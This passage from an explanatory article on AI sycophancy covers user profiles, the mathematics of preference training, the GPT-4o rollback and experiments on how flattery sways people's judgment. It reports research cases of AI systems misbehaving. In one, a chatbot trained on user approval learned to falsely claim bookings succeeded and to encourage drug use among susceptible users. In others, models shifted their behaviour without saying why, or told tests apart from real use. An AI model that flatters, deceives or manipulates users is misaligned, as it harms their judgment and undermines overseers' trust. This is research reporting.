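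Kumar and Garrabrant also worried in 2019 that, because people pursue goals, a system built to predict them might end up with parts that pursue their own goals. They thought human models made this only slightly more likely. Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains, or whether anything outside the character has goals. The answers may change as companies do more of the later training. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* (2026) considers whether the Assistant's traits spread into everything the model writes.

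### Memory and user profiles

Chatting with a model does not normally change its parameters. The model can refer to earlier messages because the application puts them back into its input each time the user writes. Memory between conversations usually works in a similar way: the application saves some text about the user and inserts it into later inputs, where it affects the reply like any other text. For example, if the saved text includes the fact that the user is vegetarian, the model is unlikely to suggest a steak recipe.

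Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, made such profiles to study flattery. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers divided each student's history into chunks of 5,000 tokens and had a language model go through them in turn, extracting details for a profile. They then gave the profile to an assistant and told it to personalise its answers. Commercial products can draw on much more data. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram.

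An email address alone can change an assistant's behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's account email address in the model's input and can keep memory files about the user. For *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 user identities, some belonging to well-known people, and gave Claude tasks where the user's identity should make no difference. In most tests, they supplied an email address and a memory file with the person's name and occupation.

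Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would when the user was a prominent figure in AI. Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Its written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials, so someone monitoring the reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

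Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in these shifts. But the experiment shows that a profile can be as little as a name. The model can draw on whatever it learned about that person during pretraining, and may then treat them differently without any company having planned it.

### How accurate the guesses are

For people who aren't famous, a model can use only the conversation and any saved profile. Jain and colleagues had two models describe each student's politics after the two weeks, then asked the students how accurate the descriptions were. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's descriptions reasonably accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models were better at describing personality, perhaps because requests for everyday help reveal more about it than about politics. These ratings may be too high, since people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as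 accurate.

An assistant can also learn about a user by asking questions. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, though their success varied a lot between tasks. But another language model played the user, and real people may be less consistent or less willing to answer.

Chen and colleagues' 2024 dashboard showed users a chatbot's guesses about them. In a test with 19 people, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Guessing "adult, graduate, woman" every time would have scored about 86%, provided nobody was over 64, because all the participants had degrees, nearly all were under 35, and 11 were women. Over the whole conversation, the dashboard was less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

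When a conversation reveals little about the user, models fall back on a default, but researchers find different defaults depending on how they test for them. Holmov and colleagues found that their three models assumed a male, European, middle-income user with no strong politics, though with little confidence. Choi and colleagues asked one of the same models, Llama 3.1, to write a story about the user, and it almost always made the main character a woman. A model can also represent a trait internally without using it much. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that a small version of Llama represented users' ages but was poor at stating them or adapting its answers to them.

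Wrong guesses can still affect the answers people get. The chatbot in the dashboard study took one man for a woman, although he had never mentioned his gender, so it kept suggesting dresses to him. Three other participants found that it gave them longer and more detailed answers after they set their gender to male.

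## How training on human approval produces sycophancy

Preference training partly determines how an assistant uses its guesses about a user. It can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

### From raters' choices to a model's habits

Suppose a user who is writing a speech wants to include the "fact" that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. One possible answer praises the idea and supplies a sentence. Another points out that the claim is false. A rater compares the two and picks one. Developers commonly turn such choices into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that

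P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters choose each half the time. If one answer scores 0.2 higher, they choose it 55% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, they choose it 88% of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score wouldn't change these percentages.

The reward model learns to assign these scores. For each pair, training adjusts the model to reduce −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which makes the choices people made more probable under the model. The calculation uses which answer the rater chose but not why, so training raises an answer's score in the same way whether the rater liked it for its accuracy or its warmth.

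Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started, partly because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the new model's probability, the aim is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a small β lets the reward change the model a lot.

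At the best possible π, moving a tiny amount of probability ε from answer B to answer A cannot improve the total. The move would raise the average reward by ε(r(A) − r(B)). It would raise the penalty by εβ[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]. At the optimum these two amounts are equal. Writing Δr for r(A) − r(B), dividing by εβ and taking exponentials gives

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp(Δr/β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(Δr/β). If the original model agrees with the claim about the Great Wall 20% of the time, the odds of agreement are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If raters favour agreement over correction by only 55 to 45, agreement gets about 0.2 more reward. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises the odds to about 1.85 and the rate of agreement from 20% to about 65%.

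The result depends heavily on β. In the same example, a β of 0.2 would give about 40% agreement and a β of 0.05 about 93%. The result also depends on which response raters favor. If correction earned the extra 0.2 instead, training with a β of 0.1 would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%, so training on approval can also reduce sycophancy when raters value accuracy enough.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this result to work out when training makes sycophancy worse (their β is the reciprocal of the one used here). If β is large, it is enough to compare the average reward for agreeing with the average reward for correcting. If β is small, the exponential gives enormous weight to the highest-scoring answers, and comparing averages can mislead. For example, suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other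 10%, which are unusually charming, score 0.5. Agreement then earns less on average, and gentle training with β at 1 slightly reduces it, from 20% to 19.7%. But with β at 0.1, agreement rises to about 79%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are charming ones.

### What raters reward

Human raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen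 by more than about six percentage points. Six points corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 in the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap in the worked example is realistic.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for truthful answers with its scores for polished answers that endorsed the mistake. It scored the polished answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the polished answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had picked each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these are extreme cases of the charming answers in the example above.

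A rater may also prefer an agreeable answer because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta graded how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with users, and whether the users' claims deserved agreement, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). The two answers were equally agreeable in about 40% of comparisons from HH-RLHF and in most comparisons from the other two datasets. Where the answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. They did so 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which draws its raters from five countries. The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

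False claims about moral or personal matters are a better test. For these, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 points in HH-RLHF, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that feedback would be more sycophantic when the person who writes a question also judges the answers, since people who share a misconception will favour answers that confirm it. Chatbot Arena's voters do judge answers to their own questions, but the collections also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison does not settle whether the conjecture is correct.

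To test what reward models learn from such data, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

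Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 admirable-sounding values that might lead an AI judge to favour flattery, and had Claude write marking criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid awkward corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and another copy on criteria favouring the opposite value. Models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. The difference was modest even though the values were chosen to produce one, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

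### How much sycophancy comes earlier

Preference training can only multiply odds that a model already has, so the starting point matters. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used three tests. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another counts how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, where 50% would be neutral. The last covers personal advice, and measures things like excessive validation and reluctance to question the user's account. The averages for the three models are:

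| Test | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Sycophancy in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the rest. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from the final training stage, which rewards answers a computer can check and has no obvious connection with approval.

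These findings are a serious objection to the simple story that human approval turns an honest model into a flatterer. But they are compatible with the formula. If the reward favours agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, the overall effect of training could be small, and could either increase or reduce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three models' training data, the answers raters chose were on average more sycophantic than the ones they rejected, judging by an internal pattern associated with sycophancy.

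Human approval may also have influenced the earlier stages. Much of the instruction-tuning data came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training, and a small model that imitates them could pick up their habits. Yang and colleagues could not measure this effect. Their result shows that a developer cannot prevent sycophancy by fixing the preference data alone. It does not show that training on approval is harmless, especially when companies optimise for approval harder or collect it directly from users.

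### Training on users' own feedback

A model usually knows little about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only what pleases them on average. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation and can then press a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated what a model might learn from such feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on the approval of simulated users, played by language models.

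In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users described temptations such as drugs or violence and gave a thumbs-up to encouragement. The chatbot had refused to encourage these users before training, but began to do so within a few rounds.

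Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A small minority is enough because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt reveals what sort of person wrote it, the model can please that person without losing approval from anyone else. A model that could not tell users apart would have had to treat them all the same way, and sensible advice would have earned more approval overall.

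This is the clearest experimental case of a human model turning ordinary approval-seeking into manipulation, but the researchers made susceptible users easy to identify, because the users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when Williams and colleagues removed this hint. However, the users were still simulations with consistent tastes, and real thumbs-up data are much messier. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite another group's work with human annotators, in which ordinary preference training taught models to mislead the people rating them.

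Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on public safety tests. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then more often talked users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. The models trained on user approval often did no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference between them.

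### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions replies that supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

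OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals during training, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added newer data, changes to memory, and a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

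A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than an honest one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.14 lower overall. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher. At a β of 0.1, a model that started out flattering users 20% of the time would end up doing so 6% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, though neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not give its actual weights in either account.

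OpenAI had tested the update before release, and its standard tests, including tests of behaviour, generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone than sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy specifically. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

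By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

Kumar and Garrabrant's warning about audits fits this episode closely. Training had partly aimed at making users like the model, and the A/B test then measured whether they did, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was good. The expert testers' judgment was closer to an independent audit, and they noticed a hint of the fault. However, OpenAI never published an experiment that isolated the thumbs signal, so its contribution to the fault is uncertain. The model had learned to please users in single exchanges, but it hadn't learned to hide the flattery, and ordinary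 users also noticed it within days.

### Whether knowing the user makes it worse

Jain and colleagues used their 38 students' chat histories to test the prediction that a better model of the user makes sycophancy worse. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explain policies on American political topics such as abortion and taxes, once with a student's chat history and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale.

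Having the history made no significant difference on average, but the explanations moved towards a student's politics when the model had inferred them accurately. The students rated both the model's accuracy and how closely the explanations matched their views. Each extra point of accuracy went with a closer match, by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A model with a very accurate picture of a student's politics therefore matched the student's views about a quarter to almost half a point more closely than a model with none.

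This supports the prediction, though the sample was small, all the participants were students, and each rated only ten pairs of explanations. The researchers also did not control how much information each model had. Students who talk openly about politics may differ from those who don't. Because the same people rated both the models' guesses and the explanations, generous raters could account for part of the link.

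The results were different for flattery in personal advice. Jain and colleagues gave five models stories adapted from a Reddit forum, in which readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and counted how often the models' answers did not suggest any wrongdoing. Adding a memory profile of a student raised the rate by about 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. How well the model understood the student's personality did not matter in the two models the researchers checked. Long conversations containing nothing about the student also made some models more agreeable, including Llama, by 15 points. The instruction to personalise that came with the profile may have mattered more than the profile's contents.

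Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these possibilities by giving models the wrong person's profile. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, each from a particular invented user, and tested 14 models. The right user's profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, while somebody else's profile made hardly any difference. So the profile's content mattered, perhaps because these messages were written to suit the person described, whereas Jain and colleagues' Reddit stories had nothing to do with the students.

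The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. It shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A cue in the message itself had a larger effect than any profile. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

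### Remedies and their measured effects

One possible repair, based on the formula, is to subtract the unwanted bonus from the reward. In the Great Wall example, deducting 0.2 from the reward for agreeing with a false claim makes the multiplier exp(0), or 1, so agreement stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues proved that such a penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy while changing the rest of the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

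Such a penalty needs a program that can recognise agreement, which is hard when the model agrees through selective emphasis or by leaving out an objection. It also requires knowing which claims are false. A model trained to score well may learn forms of agreement that the program misses, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when they filtered out its lies. The penalty also only returns the model to its original rate, which was already high in Yang and colleagues' models.

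Better judges reduce sycophancy, if developers can get them. Sharma and colleagues had a model write thousands of sycophantic replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, then used different reward models to pick the best one. With Claude 2's reward model, about 75% of the chosen replies endorsed the mistake. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% did, because for some misconceptions none of the replies was truthful. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input also helped, but less.

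Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy in a finished model by changing its internal activity. Yang and colleagues identified a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy in each of their three models and subtracted it while the model answered 20 prompts containing misguided beliefs. On a 100-point scale, average sycophancy fell from 27 to 16 in OLMo 3 without making the answers noticeably less coherent. It fell by 5 and 6 points in the other two models, but those drops could have been due to chance.

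After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not report how much these changes helped. But the differences between current models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over sycophancy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without profiles, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%, and some Claude models were close to zero on messages written to provoke it.

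Making an assistant agree less can also leave it needlessly negative. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Sonnet 5 also remarked more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on its behaviour from this.

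## What sycophantic assistants do to users' judgment

A sycophantic assistant would do little harm if its users discounted its praise. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving people agreeable and less agreeable chatbots and comparing their opinions and choices afterwards. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often assistants take the user's side, then tested how this affects people who have quarrelled with someone.

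### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues sent 11,587 prompts to 11 models. Of these, 3,027 were requests for personal advice. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In each of these posts, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The remaining 6,560 prompts were statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

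The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. In one dispute, the writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. Reddit users judged that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the underlying counts in a preprint with the same title. On the requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so 87% of the time on average, a difference of 48 points. On the Reddit posts the difference was 51 points, because the choice of posts fixed the human rate at zero. According to Stanford University's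 *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% covers both sets of prompts. A relative increase of 49% over the human rate for advice would have put the models at 58%, but they endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which were the majority. Across all replies to the requests for advice, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and explicitly disapproved 3% of the time, while people approved 12% of the time and disapproved 19%. So the models differed from people at least as much in how rarely they objected as in how often they approved. Only about 10% of all replies about the harmful acts explicitly endorsed them. However, a person who gets help with a bad plan, without comment, may take that as approval.

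The Reddit result is hard to interpret alone. Readers had blamed the writer of every post, so a model that answered at random would have scored 50%. The low rate of disapproval in the advice replies is better evidence that the models favour users. Reddit is also a debatable standard. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a human reply told an advice-seeker "You're deluded". They got similar results using judgments from paid online workers. But they accepted in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their July 2026 reply to a letter in *Science*, that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

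The models are also old. Cheng and colleagues tested them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, between March and August 2025. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that newer models vary greatly. Results may depend on how researchers access even a single model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat window with the programming interface that most researchers use, and found large differences in how the models responded to delusional and conspiratorial users.

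### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The researchers chose posts in which Reddit users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. In one post, a man spending Christmas at his brother's house tells relatives that his wife is six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply telling them either that they were in the wrong or that they were not. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their behaviour.

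In the third experiment, participants chatted live with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions were polite and sympathetic.

The table shows how participants who got the sycophantic version differed from those who got the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

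| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel | 804 | Warm or machine-like wording | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined quarrel | 801 | Whether the reply was said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own past quarrel | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

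The effects were smaller when the quarrel was real, perhaps because participants already had firm views about it. Still, a point on a seven-point scale is a lot for one short chat. In the messages, about 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

These comparisons are between an AI that always approves and one that always condemns, so the differences could arise because the sycophantic version made people surer of themselves, because the disapproving version made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

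It is also unclear who was right in the quarrels discussed in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately chose ones in which reasonable arguments could support either side, such as a quarrel over not inviting a sibling to a party. Some participants who felt justified afterward may have been right, and the disapproving version may have talked others into apologies they did not owe. The experiment shows that an assistant's verdict can sway people considerably, but not that the sycophantic version made their judgments less accurate.

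No one checked what participants did afterwards, either. The ratings measure what people thought they should do, and the messages were addressed to imaginary relatives. Someone who says in a survey that she has nothing to apologise for may still apologise to her sister later.

### Why tone and labels made little difference

Rewriting a reply in the style of a close friend did not significantly change its effect on participants' judgments, probably because the warm and machine-like versions gave the same verdict and arguments. The arguments were one-sided. In the live chats, the sycophantic version mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving version. The experiment can rule out only a large effect of tone. Within its margin of error, warm wording could have weakened sycophancy's effect on participants' sense of being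 in the right by about half a point, or strengthened it by about 0.4 points.

Participants trusted the same reply more, and rated it more highly, when they believed a person had written it. But labeling the reply as human or AI did not significantly change how far it moved their judgment of the quarrel. People can use an argument that they did nothing wrong just as easily whoever supplies it, so telling users that advice comes from an AI is unlikely to protect their judgment.

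Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, reported 6% to 9% more trust in the AI that gave them, and were 13% more willing to use it again. This supports the prediction that people give higher ratings to replies that look good than to replies that are good, at least for the imagined quarrels, where the preferred replies contradicted Reddit's verdict. However, the comparison was with an AI that had just told participants they had behaved badly.

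People might be able to correct for flattery if they noticed it. Stanford University's account suggests that they could not notice it, because participants described the sycophantic and disapproving versions as objective equally often. But this evidence is weak, since only 7% of participants who used the sycophantic version and 8% of those who used the disapproving one mentioned objectivity at all when they wrote about the chat.

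### Comparisons with a neutral assistant or none

Later experiments added the missing comparisons, and the effects were often smaller. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues did not report how strongly participants felt they were in the right, so the result does not directly contradict the *Science* paper. But it suggests that the disapproving version of the AI may have produced much of the difference in the earlier experiments.

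Results on political opinions also depend on the comparison. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss issues such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. A control group talked about cats and dogs instead, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). Chatbots told to validate users made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots told to challenge users had the opposite effect. Standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which summarizes the experiments.

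In their last experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts and validation. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for making attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the finding that warm wording made little difference in the quarrels. A developer could therefore remove all the compliments and still have an assistant that makes users' attitudes more extreme.

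One-sided examples can mislead even a careful reasoner, as *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose a user is trying to discover a rule that generates sequences of numbers, and guesses "even numbers going up by two". The true rule is "any rising numbers". The user asks an assistant for examples, and it picks ones that fit the guess. If the user believes that the examples come from the true rule, each example d should multiply the odds in favour of the guess by

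p(d | guess) / p(d | true rule).

If the guess allows 50 equally likely sequences and the true rule allows 5,000, this ratio is 100. After two examples, the odds have risen by a factor of 10,000, although the user has learned nothing about the rule. Examples drawn at random from the true rule would soon have included one that refuted the guess. In an experiment with a similar task, people who worked with an ordinary GPT model became about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident over three rounds. People given random examples saw numbers that did not fit what they expected.

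Conlon and Schwardmann found that even a sycophantic assistant can supply enough useful information to outweigh its bias. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them for small amounts of real money, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an AI before making about two thirds of the decisions, picked at random, and made the rest without one.

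The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. It raised 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it and flattered users in all 30 tasks. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. After a chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in tasks without a chat. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to drive people further apart.

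A second version, told to be more sycophantic, weakened this benefit but still did not push people further apart than having no AI. Sycophancy therefore influenced choices, but the information in the chats offset its effect. This was a better test of behaviour than the quarrel experiments because participants made actual choices. But the assistant had an easier job, because each chat normally began with a description of the whole problem, whereas in a quarrel the assistant gets only the user's side. If the user leaves out the insult that started the argument, the assistant may have no overlooked facts to point out.

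### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, often involving a questionable plan such as ending a friendship. Compared with people who had a neutral AI, those with a sycophantic one came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the AI over friends and family for advice. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

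They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people, and they were no less intellectually humble and no more certain of their views. Small changes could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but the satisfaction result came from one exploratory measure and needs replication.

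An assistant can also seek a relationship without agreeing with everything the user says. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) created five versions of a Llama model by adding or subtracting an internal pattern of activity. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The most distant were cold and formal. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday.

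At first, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the friendly versions significantly more helpful. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations with the friendly versions ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Both effects were strongest for moderately friendly versions, while the friendliest ones put people off. Letting the model see a user's earlier conversations mostly made no difference.

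Friendliness had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues also looked for behavioural signs of attachment by offering participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI in their own time. About 44% accepted, twice the rate among people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. But friendly versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than distant ones.

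In preference training, raters usually judge single conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found a friendly model more engaging than a less friendly one in their first conversation, but the gap was much smaller a month later. A developer relying on such ratings would choose a friendlier assistant than users would want after using it for a while.

### When validation helps

Sometimes a user needs to hear that she is right. A woman who feels guilty for refusing her brother a third loan may have done nothing wrong, and an assistant that automatically sided with her brother would serve her badly. Meng, whose letter prompted the reply in *Science*, argued that reducing sycophancy could also make assistants seem less empathetic and less usable, according to excerpts on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026).

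*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people felt less respected by an AI designed to be objective than by a very sycophantic one, rating them 3.66 and 4.47 out of 5 for respect. But their ratings of the very sycophantic AI and an ordinary one did not differ significantly. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the neutral one, but over three weeks their emotional wellbeing was no different.

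When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI for three turns each, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt understood, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

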